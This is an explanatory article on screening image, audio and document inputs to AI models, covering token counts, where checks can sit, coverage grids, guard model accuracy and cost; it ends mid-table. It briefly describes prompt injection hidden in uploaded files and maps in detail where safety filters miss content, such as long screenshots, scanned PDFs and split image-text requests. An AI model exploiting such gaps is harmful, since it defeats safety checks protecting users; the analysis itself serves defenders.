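# Cost, latency and coverage in deciding whether to screen image, audio and document inputs to AI models

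## How images, audio and documents reach a model and where they can be checked

Many AI products accept photographs, voice recordings, video and documents as well as typed text. Each type of input is a *modality*. Companies usually surround the model with automatic safety checks for requests or material they forbid. Checking what the user sends is *input screening*, and checking what the model produces is *output screening*. Developers built most of these checks for text, and *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025), a paper about a screening system for businesses, called the existing ones "almost exclusively text-based". Extending the checks to pictures and sound costs money and can make users wait, so a company has to decide how far to go. Its options depend on how a picture or recording gets into the model.

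### From a photo to tokens

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a bottle of drain cleaner to a chat product and types, "Can I mix this with bleach?" The product sends the photo and the question to the *served model*, the main model that answers the user. With Claude, Anthropic's model family, both go in a single request.

A language model works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one, so the typed question comes to about ten. The photo has to become tokens too. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude processes an image in *patches*, squares of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one token. An image of width $w$ and height $h$ therefore costs

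$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the photo measures 1920 by 1080 pixels, that makes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, or about one cent at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In the usual design, an encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the served model processes these lists alongside the ones that stand for words. The model can often read the warning label on the bottle this way. A text filter can't, because at no point on this path does the label exist as a string of characters.

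Anthropic and OpenAI shrink large images before their models process them. Claude models before version 4.7 take at most 1,568 visual tokens per image, so for those models Anthropic reduces the same photo to 1456 by 819 pixels, which takes 1,560 tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and its own size limits. Its GPT-6 Astra model would need 2,040 patches for the photo, which OpenAI bills as 2,448 tokens. Resizing matters for screening because it can make small print illegible, so a check on the original file examines a different picture from the one the model receives. The original file can also contain material that never reaches the model. Neither company's models process an image's metadata, and Claude uses only the first frame of an animation.

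### Sound and documents

If the person had spoken the question, the sound could have taken either of two routes. In the first, the model processes the audio directly. Google's Gemini models do this, converting each second of sound into 32 tokens, or 1,920 per minute, according to Google's *Audio understanding*. The software first lowers the audio quality and merges stereo channels into one, but Gemini can still interpret sounds other than speech, such as sirens or birdsong.

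In the second route, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a text model receives only the transcript. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes both routes for companies that build on OpenAI's models. They can use a single model that interprets audio and replies in speech, or a "chained" pipeline of speech recognition, text model and speech synthesis. In the chained pipeline, the builder can run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. With the single model, a builder who wants to check text has to obtain a transcript alongside the conversation.

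Documents can reach a model as text, as images or as both. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, Claude receives each page of a PDF as an image along with its extracted text. The text typically uses 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, in addition to the image tokens. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, OpenAI also sends both for PDFs, but it extracts only the text from Word and PowerPoint files and leaves out embedded images and charts. For spreadsheets, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. So a photo on a slide reaches the model if the user uploads the slides as a PDF, but not if they upload the PowerPoint file.

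When several uploaded documents together exceed 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, puts part of each into the conversation and the rest only into a search index. Passages from that index can enter the conversation later, in response to a question. A check run only on the initial text would miss them.

### The harms at issue

Some images, chiefly child sexual abuse material (CSAM), are illegal whatever text the user types with them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload such material to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it. Asking for a description of a picture is one of the most ordinary requests users make, and it contains nothing that would make a text filter block it.

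A harmful request can also arrive as a photo of a written question or a recording of someone speaking it. A text filter might well have caught the same words if they had been typed, but it can miss them here because it never receives them as text. A check that accepts images helps little if it doesn't cover the harm in question. OpenAI's moderation model, which is free for developers, accepts images, but it supports some categories, such as hate and advice on illegal acts, only for text. If it receives an image without text, it returns a score of zero in those categories.

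Files can also carry hidden instructions, an attack known as *prompt injection*. An attacker puts text in a document or image that is meant for the model rather than the human reader, hoping the model will follow it. The user who uploads the file may be the victim. There are few public examples of this attack in images. Avinash and colleagues collected 5,999 text examples for prompt injection, counting attacks and harmless inputs together, and made the same number of audio clips from them, but had no images.

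In the drain-cleaner request, neither the photo nor the question means much alone, so a check that examines them separately can't identify what the user is asking about. Avinash and colleagues deliberately left such pairs out of their data, keeping only single inputs and images with writing on them.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest place to check an input is the raw file, before any resizing or extraction. Software can compute an image's *perceptual hash*, a fingerprint that still matches after someone resizes or compresses the file, and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that builders consider this for products that handle visual media, along with classifiers for images that are on no list. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the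 American clearing house for such cases. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them and a classifier for new images for 2,018. These figures don't measure how much new material both tools missed.

A check can instead run on text taken from the file, such as a transcript of audio, the text layer of a PDF, or the words that a text-recognition program finds in a photo. A company can then reuse its existing text filter, but the filter can't check anything the extraction leaves out. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that transcription discards hostile tone, urgency and background sound, and Avinash and colleagues make the same complaint.

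Both papers present systems that process sound directly, but neither gives strong evidence that what transcription loses matters. The main comparison by Zhu and colleagues has no audio scores for the text-only systems, so it doesn't show how well transcribing first would have worked. Avinash and colleagues synthesised speech from written examples, with varied accents and emotions, and gave each clip the label of its text. Angry and calm readings of the same text therefore get the same label, so the data can't show that tone should change the verdict. The loss is probably small for a spoken request for forbidden instructions, where the harm is in the words, and larger for a threat.

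A later check can run inside the served model, using internal signals that the model already computes. A small classifier that does this is called an *activation probe*. The next place to check is the answer, which is often text even when the input was a picture, so an ordinary text filter can examine it. A builder can ask OpenAI to return moderation scores for the input and output along with an answer, but the model generates the answer regardless of the scores, and the builder has to decide whether to show it. If the product streams the answer, the output scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated, and the user may already have read it.

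The last place to check inputs is the stored log. *Delayed review*, a check on stored traffic after the user has received the answer, can't prevent that answer, but it can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. It also requires stored data. Anthropic lists PDF requests on most of its models as eligible for "zero data retention", which would leave the developer little to review later.

Which of these places a company can use depends on its position in the chain. A developer that serves its own model can use all of them. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once during a conversation, each detecting one type of harm, and it compares uploaded images with hash databases on its first-party products. But many businesses get Claude through a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The host can check files, requests and answers as they pass through its systems,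 and if it also operates the model, it could in principle place a check inside the model. A host that can run these checks doesn't necessarily do so. Amazon uses hash-matching software from the child-safety organisation Thorn on its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, but it offers the same software to its business customers through an online marketplace and leaves them to decide whether to install it.

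The company that builds the product gets the file first. It can check the raw file, the extracted text and the model's answer, and keep its own logs, but it normally can't access the internals of a model that someone else runs. OpenAI holds such companies responsible for their users' compliance with the law. It notifies a company when it sees one of the company's users try to upload CSAM, and bans companies that fail to remedy a persistent pattern. Anthropic's statements about hash matching cover only first-party services, so a company that uses a model through a cloud host should be careful about assuming that someone else will check the images it sends.

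### Guard models and their errors

At most of these places the checker is a *guard model*, a separate model that judges whether an input or output breaks a safety policy. Some guards return only a score for each type of harm. Zhu and colleagues' guard reads the user's prompt and the served model's response, writes out its reasoning, and then gives one verdict on the prompt and another on the response. Guards for audio are still rare. Of the 23 models in their comparison on harmful prompts, 12 have scores for text alone and only three have scores for audio. Two of those three are their own, and the third is a general-purpose model not built as a guard.

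A guard can fail by missing something harmful or by flagging something harmless. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Take 1,000 inputs, 20 of them harmful, and a guard with invented but plausible error rates:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
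| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, and the false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Only 18 of the 67 flags, about a quarter, are correct. If one input in 1,000 were harmful, the same guard would raise about 50 false alarms for at most one correct flag. Harmful inputs are probably rare on most products, so the false positive rate largely determines how many ordinary users a guard will obstruct.

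When a guard returns a score, the company chooses the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. When Amazon scanned AI training data for CSAM, it intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). No user was waiting for an answer during that scan, but the same threshold on a chat product would turn away people with family photos.

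Both measures also depend on who decided what counts as harmful. Avinash and colleagues had a large model re-examine the labels in public safety datasets, with humans auditing samples, and about 21 percent of the text labels changed. Of those, 9,738 went from violation to harmless and 341 went the other way. Passing those 9,738 texts would lower a guard's recall under the old labels but count as correct under the new ones.

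### What the deployer has to decide

The deployer, the company that offers the product to users, must decide which modalities to check, for which harms, and how soon. A *blocking check* must finish before the input or the answer goes through, so the user waits for it. A delayed review adds no wait, but it happens too late to protect that user from a bad answer. The deployer must also choose a *sampling rate*, the share of traffic it checks. These choices can differ by harm. For example, a company could compare every uploaded image with a list of known illegal ones before the model starts work, run a guard model on the text of every PDF, and send one in ten voice conversations to an audio guard overnight.

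## What it means for a type of input to be covered

*Coverage* is the set of combinations of modality, harm category and product on which a check runs. Describing coverage as "images" is too coarse, because a company that advertises image screening may check uploaded photos only for nudity, and may do so in its phone app but not in the version it sells to other businesses.

### The coverage grid

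Coverage can be laid out as a grid with one cell for each combination of input type, kind of harm and product. For example, one cell is for hate speech in text typed into the phone app, and another is for advice on crime in photos sent through the app. A cell is covered if something checks for that combination.

The same screening service can cover different types of input depending on how a company connects to it. Google Cloud's Model Armor, for example, screens prompts and answers. According to Google Cloud, developers who call Model Armor directly can send it text, documents and images. They can also turn it on through one of six integrations with other Google Cloud products, but five of those screen only text, and the sixth, with Gemini Enterprise, screens text and documents.

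Coverage can also depend on the cloud region. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* describes the image filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the screening service of Amazon's cloud division. The filter checks images for six categories of harm in four regions, including Frankfurt and Tokyo. In the regions where AWS offers it as a preview, including London and Mumbai, it checks for only four categories, omitting criminal misconduct and attacks on the model's instructions.

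### Effective coverage

A check can run in a cell and still miss most of the harm there. *Effective coverage* is the share of all harmful inputs that the checks catch:

$$E = \sum_{c} s_c \, r_c$$

Here $c$ indexes the cells of the grid, $s_c$ is the share of all harmful inputs that fall in cell $c$, and $r_c$ is the recall of the check in that cell, or zero if no check runs there.

Suppose a company runs a chat app, which takes text and images, and a phone line, which takes speech. It cares about two harms, graphic violence and advice on committing crimes. The numbers in this example are invented.

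| Product | Modality | Harm | Share of harmful inputs | Recall | Caught, as a share of all harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Text | Criminal advice | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Chat app | Text | Graphic violence | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Chat app | Image | Criminal advice | 15% | 0 (no check) | 0% |
| Chat app | Image | Graphic violence | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Phone line | Audio | Criminal advice | 8% | 0 (no check) | 0% |
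| Phone line | Audio | Graphic violence | 2% | 0 (no check) | 0% |
| Total | | | 100% | | 57% |

The company could truthfully advertise that its chat app screens both text and images, even though its checks catch 57 percent of harmful inputs. It can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Raising recall on text from 80 to 90 percent would add 6 percentage points, while extending the image check to criminal advice, at the same 60 percent recall, would add 9.

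The hard part is estimating the shares. A company knows least about the cells it doesn't check, because they produce no flags, so it has to examine a sample of that traffic. The shares can also change. If half of the people who type requests for criminal advice switched to sending photos of their requests, effective coverage would fall from 57 to 37 percent, even though every check worked as well as before.

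The formula also counts every harmful input equally, so an insult counts as much as a request for help with a nerve agent. A company that cares more about severe harms can weight the shares by severity. Effective coverage also means little without the false positive rate, because a check that flags every input scores 100 percent.

### When a zero means "not checked"

OpenAI's free moderation model is a good test of the definition, because its coverage is uneven and OpenAI publishes the details. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists 13 categories of harm. Six accept images as well as text, and seven accept only text:

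| Type of harm | Text and images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | violence; violence/graphic | |
| Self-harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | |
| Sexual content | sexual | sexual/minors |
| Hate | | hate; hate/threatening |
| Harassment | | harassment; harassment/threatening |
| Advice on illegal acts | | illicit; illicit/violent |

The model doesn't classify audio or video. Its six image categories haven't changed since launch, when OpenAI wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it was working to add more. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *omni-moderation*, still lists only one dated version, from September 2024.

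When an image is sent alone, the model returns a score of zero in its text-only categories. OpenAI defines a score as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the input contains the harm in question. A zero for "illicit" therefore makes a photo of shoplifting instructions look harmless, even though the model hasn't checked it for that harm. Code that relies only on the overall flag will let the photo through.

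The mistake can also affect a company's later decisions. If the company averages its logged scores to find out whether images are a problem, the zeros will make uploaded photos look safer than typed text, and the company may conclude that it doesn't need an image check for criminal advice.

OpenAI distinguishes the two kinds of zero with a field in each result, `category_applied_input_types`, which lists the input types that each category's score applies to. For a photo sent alone, the list for "illicit" is empty.

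Developers should use this field, not the scores, to tell which categories the model checked. In OpenAI's sample result for a single frame of a war film, "violence" scores 0.86 and has "image" in its list. "Illicit" has an empty list, meaning the model did not check it, but its score is about 0.0005, not zero. The lowest score in the sample is for self-harm instructions, which the model did check. Neither a test for exact zeros nor a cut-off for very small scores would therefore separate checked from unchecked categories.

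The developer has to check that the list contains "image", not just that it isn't empty. If the user sends the same photo with the question "What does this say?", the list for "illicit" should contain "text", because the model has scored the question but not the photo.

Other services report gaps differently. Google Cloud's Model Armor returns one field for whether any filter matched and another for whether all, some or none of the filters ran. This is clearer, but only helps if the developer's code reads the second field. That field matters in ordinary use because Model Armor skips files larger than 4 MB, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes a field that shows whether a result came from text or an image. This helps explain a flag, but a developer who gets no flag still needs to know which checks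 ran.

### How well a check works where it runs

Recall can vary a great deal between cells, even for one guard model. Llama Guard 4 is a guard with 12 billion parameters from Meta, and developers can download it and run it themselves. The chip maker NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, gives these launch figures:

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Change in recall from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
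| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
| Single image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
| Multiple images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

Based on these figures, a company that used Llama Guard 4 to screen its image inputs would enter about 0.4 to 0.6 in the image cells, not 1. The drop from English to other languages is as large as the drop from text to a single image, so a company with users in many countries should also split its text cells by language.

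These figures come from Meta's in-house test set, not from a public benchmark or real traffic. The English and image figures are averages that weight 13 harm categories equally, so a product whose harmful images mostly fall in one or two categories could see a very different recall. Part of the 20-point gain on multiple images comes from the older model's limit of one image, which meant that Meta gave it only the last image of each set. The 41 and 61 percent figures also don't show that extra images make harm easier to spot, because the two tests may contain different material.

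These figures measure how well the guard classifies a model's answers, which is their most important limitation for input screening. Its recall on users' prompts is probably lower, at least for images. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, a catalogue page for an earlier guard in the same family, reports much lower recall and higher false positive rates on prompts than on answers. The page explains this with the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" and attaches a photo of several objects. Whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means, which the guard often can't determine. The page recommends checking the model's answer in such cases.

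A newer guard shows similar variation within a single modality. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that takes text and one image. The guard classified 89 percent of prompts correctly on VLGuard, a public test with images, but 55 percent on another, MM-SafetyBench. NVIDIA's scores on MM-SafetyBench are consistent with every prompt in the test being harmful, in which case the 55 percent is the guard's recall. A single recall figure for images can therefore hide a large difference between kinds of harmful image, so a company has to measure recall on material like its own.

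### What the cloud providers cover

Many companies will buy screening from a cloud provider or build it with a provider's tools. Besides Bedrock Guardrails, the main options include Azure AI Content Safety, described in Microsoft's *Harm categories*, and Model Armor, described in Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data* explains how to add an image check to NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that uses a second model to check whether the user's message is safe. All four can check text.

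| Product | Harm categories | Images | Image and text judged together | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Yes, if the developer turns the check on | Accepts both, but AWS doesn't describe a joint judgment | None described |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Yes | Yes | None described |
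| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, CSAM; also prompt injection, sensitive data and malicious links | Yes, in preview, one per request | No | Text only |
| NVIDIA, NeMo Guardrails | Whatever the developer writes into the instructions; 13 in NVIDIA's example | Yes, through a model that accepts images | Yes | None described |

Google Cloud states that Model Armor doesn't support audio or video, and the guides to the other three products describe no check for either. A company that runs a voice product on one of these services has to transcribe speech before screening it, or find an audio guard elsewhere.

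The categories also differ. Azure has no general category for advice on committing crimes, which Bedrock calls "misconduct" and Model Armor partly covers under "dangerous content". Bedrock has no separate category for self-harm. In NeMo Guardrails, whose list looks the most complete, a developer adds a category by typing its name into the judge's instructions. The list therefore shows what the developer asked the judge to look for, and the judge's recall could be poor on any of those categories.

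Default settings leave further gaps. Bedrock's image check is off until the developer enables it, and only one of the service's six kinds of safeguard, the content filter, handles images, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS said it introduced image checks partly because a filter might stop a harmful description but miss an image of the same thing. Yet its sample code for setting up the filter enables images for only four of the six categories, leaving misconduct and prompt attacks checked only in text. A developer who copies the sample will screen images for violence but not for criminal advice.

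Companies often put a *gateway* between their product and these services. This program routes requests to model providers and applies checks on the way, and it can narrow coverage further. Bifrost, one such gateway, can send images to Bedrock's guardrail but doesn't send PDFs or other files. Another, described in Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, connects to Model Armor. Before version 3.14, it silently ignored results from any filter type it didn't recognise, so a new filter could have found something harmful without affecting the request. A cell is covered only if every program on the way passes the input to the check and acts on the result.

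### Hard cases

A screenshot of text is an image by file type, but its harm is in the words. OpenAI's moderation model covers typed instructions for a crime but not a screenshot of the same instructions. Bedrock and Azure check only the beginning of the text in an image. Bedrock's content filter evaluates the first 100 words. According to Microsoft, Azure's check for images with text recognises at most 1,000 characters, which is perhaps 170 words of English. Either limit is enough for a meme or a road sign, but a full page of print has around 500 words, so most of it would go unchecked.

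A guard model that accepts images can also judge such a screenshot directly. NVIDIA reports that its Nemotron guard judged 76 percent of prompts correctly on FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as pictures of text, compared with 55 percent on MM-SafetyBench. Pictures of text should therefore have a separate cell from photographs. A company can cover that cell by running text recognition on the whole image and sending the words to its text filter, as long as the recognition program doesn't stop after the first paragraph.

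A scanned page in a PDF raises a similar problem, with a more misleading label. A company might mark documents as covered because Model Armor accepts PDFs. But the service screens a document's text, not the images embedded in it, and a scanned page is an image. Unless someone has already run text recognition on the scan, the filter has no words to check and will probably find nothing wrong, but Claude can often read the page from its image. In the grid, "documents" should be at least two rows, one for pages with a text layer and one for pages without.

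The company could turn each page into a separate image and send it to an image guard, but document images seem prone to false alarms. NVIDIA ran the Nemotron guard on three sets of images and questions it assumed were harmless. The guard wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of items in a set of science diagrams and 6 percent in DocVQA, a set of questions about document images. If errors on different pages were independent, a harmless 20-page scan would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one false flag. Errors within one document are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower, but text recognition followed by a text filter still looks like the better first choice for scans.

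The last case is a photo and a question that have to be judged together, like the drain cleaner and the bleach. In an example from Microsoft, a picture of a knife replaces the verb in a sentence, making it a statement that the writer will soon hurt themselves. Separate image and text checks could each have perfect recall on their own modality and still pass both the picture and the words.

Image-and-text pairs therefore need their own row in the grid, and support for them varies by service. Azure can assess an image and its text together. Model Armor can screen an image but doesn't support requests that combine images and text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that Llama Guard 4 assesses the prompt and the image together and isn't designed to classify images alone. OpenAI's model can assess an image and text together, but only in its six image categories. A question about how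 to misuse the object in a photo belongs under "illicit", which isn't one of the six, so the model scores the question without the photo.

Even a check that accepts a photo and text together can miss the combination if the user sends the photo and asks about it two messages later. The served model has the whole conversation, but Model Armor, for example, examines each prompt on its own and keeps no history. To cover this case, the company has to send the guard the earlier photo with every later question that might refer to it.

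## What image and audio guard models cost to run

Resending an earlier photo to the guard model with every later question improves coverage, but the company pays for another image check each time. The price of a check depends mostly on the guard's size and the number of tokens it processes.

### The price of one check

Most guards that accept images are language models with an image encoder attached. For each token, such a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. One check therefore takes roughly

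$$C \approx 2NT$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes significant for very long inputs. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then $N$ is that part.

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. If an image takes up 1,500 tokens, about what older Claude models use for a large photo, checking it takes 36 trillion operations. Checking a typed message of 50 tokens takes 1.2 trillion, so the image needs 30 times as much computation.

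Prices differ by the same ratio. DeepInfra, a company that hosts models, lists the guard at $0.18 per million tokens on its product page, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. At that rate, screening a million images costs $270 and screening a million short messages costs $9. DeepInfra doesn't state how many tokens an image uses, so the $270 figure depends on the assumed 1,500 tokens per image.

Neither figure includes the policy. A guard usually needs instructions on what to look for, and it processes them on every check. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, describe an image guard whose definitions of nine kinds of harm run to about 500 words, or perhaps 700 tokens. A policy of that length changes the comparison a good deal:

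| Input | Tokens without policy | Price per million checks | Tokens with policy | Price per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 50 | $9 | 750 | $135 |
| Image | 1,500 | $270 | 2,200 | $396 |

The image now costs about three times as much as the message. A company that runs its own guard can avoid much of the policy's cost by processing it once and reusing the stored result, since the policy is the same on every check.

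It is more useful to compare the cost of a check with what the served model charges to process the same input. By that measure, the photo of the drain cleaner is much cheaper to check than a short text message. Claude Opus 5.5 charges about one cent for the photo, which came to 2,691 tokens. If Llama Guard 4 used as many tokens, checking the photo with the 700-token policy would cost $0.0006, or about 6 percent of the Opus charge. Checking a 50-token message with the same policy costs $0.000135, about two-thirds of the roughly $0.0002 that Opus charges to process it.

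Opus also processes the rest of the conversation and writes an answer, so the check is a smaller share of the total bill in both cases. The share is larger for a company that serves a cheap model. If that model cost $0.20 per million tokens, the guard would more than double the cost of processing an image.

### What moves the price

Halving an image's width and height cuts its tokens to a quarter, though small print might become illegible. At DeepInfra's price, a million images would then cost about $68, not counting the policy.

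The price also rises with the number of images. A 20-page scan at 1,500 tokens a page comes to 30,000 tokens, or about half a cent. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 mostly with prompts containing a few images, most often three, so a cautious company would split the scan into small batches and pay for the policy's tokens again with each one. Avinash and colleagues give no figures for video, but Zhu and colleagues gave image-only guards 16 frames from each clip. At 1,500 tokens a frame, that would cost about $4,300 per million clips, and the guard would miss anything that happened between frames.

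The cost of screening audio grows with its length. At Gemini's rate, a minute of audio is 1,920 tokens, slightly more than the image. An audio guard priced at $0.18 per million tokens would cost about $350 per million minutes. A transcript of ordinary speech has perhaps 200 tokens a minute, so checking the text would cost about a tenth as much. The company would also have to pay for the transcription.

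A larger guard needs proportionally more computation but may be hardly more accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained their guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared them by F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) into one number out of 100. On harmful prompts in all modalities, the smaller guard scored 86.2 and the larger 86.4. The larger one did better on video, with 81.2 against 77.7, but slightly worse on text. A company that doesn't screen video would therefore more than double its computation for almost no gain in accuracy.

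A company that serves its own model can avoid most of these costs with an activation probe. The probe in *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, added 0.82 to 2.26 percent to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model.

### Small classifiers and large guards

An image check doesn't need a language model. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a public test set. Every system ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and processed one image at a time.

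| System | Accuracy | Recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam-ViT, a classifier with 85 million parameters | 68.98% | 67.79% | 7.2 ms |
| KidsNanny, first stage | 80.27% | 89.02% | 11.7 ms |
| KidsNanny, full pipeline | 81.40% | 89.31% | 120 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2, a guard with 4 billion parameters | 64.80% | 93.56% | 1,136 ms |
| LlavaGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters | 80.36% | 83.02% | 4,138 ms |

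KidsNanny's first stage runs an image classifier and an object detector. The full pipeline adds text recognition and a 7-billion-parameter language model, which receives only the extracted words and the names of the detected objects. The language model doesn't process image tokens, which helps explain why the pipeline is much faster than LlavaGuard.

The full pipeline took ten times as long as the first stage alone and classified 12 more images correctly, with 10 fewer false alarms (123 instead of 133) and two more harmful images caught. The large guards did no better. Flagging every image would match ShieldGemma 2's accuracy at no cost, because 683 of the 1,054 images were unsafe.

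The extra stage should help most with images that contain writing. In 44 images, the words mainly determined whether the image was harmful, and the full pipeline caught all 25 harmful ones. However, Panchal and colleagues didn't run the first stage alone on those images, so it's unclear how many of the 25 it would have caught by itself. They were also testing their own company's product and have kept its design and training data private.

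The main weakness of small classifiers is that each recognises only a few harms. Xu and colleagues ran NudeNet, a nudity detector, on six sets of images, each showing one kind of harmful content, such as weapons or violence. It scored zero on the five sets that weren't about sexual content. Their own guard, SafeVision, has 8 billion parameters and averaged 89.1 percent accuracy across all six. SafeVision took 65 ms per image on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, while NudeNet took 34 ms. A company that needs to screen for many harms may therefore find one large guard cheaper than several small classifiers, if it has enough traffic to keep an expensive processor busy.

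### Paying for written reasoning

Based on token counts, a guard that writes out its reasoning should cost little more per image than one that returns only a label. GuardReasoner-Omni writes about 177 tokens per verdict, which at DeepInfra's price would add $32 to the $396 for a million images.

Measured times are much less favourable. A model can process all the tokens of an image together, but it has to generate its output tokens one at a time, and the processor has to read the whole model from memory for each one. Hosting companies therefore often charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

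In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label, with a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons before its verdict. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, ResponseGuard took 67.6 ms without an image and 88 ms more with one. The reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds, 150 times as long as ResponseGuard without an image. By Na's formula, a guard that writes $c$ tokens before its verdict needs at least about $c + 1$ times as much computation as one that writes none, which is 239 times as much here. The measured ratio is lower because the software stores intermediate results, so each new token takes less computation than a full pass over the input.

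Ten seconds still seems slow. An A6000 can read a model of this size from memory about 100 times a second, so well-tuned software could probably generate 238 tokens in two or three seconds. The gap on a production server would then be closer to 40-fold.

The reasoning might be worthwhile if it made the verdicts more accurate. On users' prompts, which input screening checks, the reasoning guard had an F1 score of 78.7, compared with 75.9 for ResponseGuard. Most of the difference came from two test sets with images, where the reasoning guard was four to five points ahead. But the guards have different base models, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Na suspects that both guards are limited by how well they perceive the image. When the reasoning guard gave its verdict, only about 6 percent of its attention, a measure of which tokens a model draws on, went to the image.

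Avinash and colleagues ran a fairer test with their guard, Protect. They trained the same base model on the same inputs and labels to answer in four formats. The version that reasoned before giving its label had a lower F1 score for violations than the label-only version in all four harm categories. For privacy violations in images, it scored 67.5 and the label-only version scored 78.3. This is the best evidence here that reasoning before labeling isn't worth its cost in routine screening, though it comes from one fairly small model.

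SafeVision's advertised time of under 100 ms per image applies only when the guard returns only a label. When it adds a short explanation, it takes 313 ms. Its average accuracy on the six image sets was 89.1 percent either way.

Explanations can still help reviewers and auditors, and companies can reduce the computation they require. Protect gives its label first, after a median of 107 ms for an image, and finishes its explanation at 738 ms. The product can act on the label right away, but the processor stays busy until the explanation is done, so it makes sense to request explanations only for flagged items. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their guard for brevity during training, which cut its reasoning from about 280 tokens to 177 without making it less accurate. Xu and colleagues cut SafeVision's running time by 18 percent by turning each category name into a single token.

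### Audio guards

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) splits audio screening between two parts that run at the same time. A small sound classifier detects sounds such as gunfire, screams or a child's voice, while a speech recogniser transcribes the recording for a text classifier to check. Simple rules then combine the results, so a company can, for example, block a child's voice combined with sexual content. A company that only wants to prevent people from cloning celebrities' voices can run the sound classifier alone.

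The authors compared AudioGuard with large audio models that they prompted to act as safety judges:

| System | Average accuracy | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 52.4% | 0.823 s |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 49.9% | 1.042 s |
| AudioGuard | 87.1% | 1.423 s |
| Qwen3-Omni | 57.5% | 1.834 s |
| GPT-Audio | 67.2% | 2.542 s |
| Gemini 3 | 74.0% | 3.245 s |

Kang and colleagues describe AudioGuard as having "substantially lower latency", but two of the five alternatives were faster. They ran AudioGuard locally on an A6000 and reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two models include network delays and any queue at the provider. The times are therefore weak evidence of which system needs more computation.

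AudioGuard's accuracy lead over Gemini 3 also depends on the test. A verdict counted as correct only if the system classified both the sound and the words correctly. On the paper's own speech recordings, which often combine a risky voice with risky content, AudioGuard scored 83 percent and Gemini 3 scored 36 percent. On four test sets from other groups, AudioGuard led by only 1 to 6 percentage points. AudioGuard was trained on the paper's risk categories, while the other models only received them in a prompt.

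Protect, which needs no transcript, took a median of 105 ms to give its label for a recording, about the same as for an image. But the slowest 5 percent of recordings took more than 321 ms, compared with 120 ms for images, probably because the recordings varied more in length than the images did in processed size.

Protect looks much cheaper to run than AudioGuard, but it uses a separate set of add-on weights for each of its four harm categories. Checking one recording for all four could take four runs. On audio, the version that gives explanations had an F1 score of 94 for prompt injection but only 51 for privacy violations.

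### Why the times are hard to compare

A processor that handles one item at a time needs one hour per million items for every 3.6 ms that an item takes. This gives a rough way to turn the measured times into costs:

| System and input | Processor | Time per item | Processor hours per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, first stage, image | RTX 4090 | 11.7 ms | 3 |
| KidsNanny, full pipeline, image | RTX 4090 | 120 ms | 33 |
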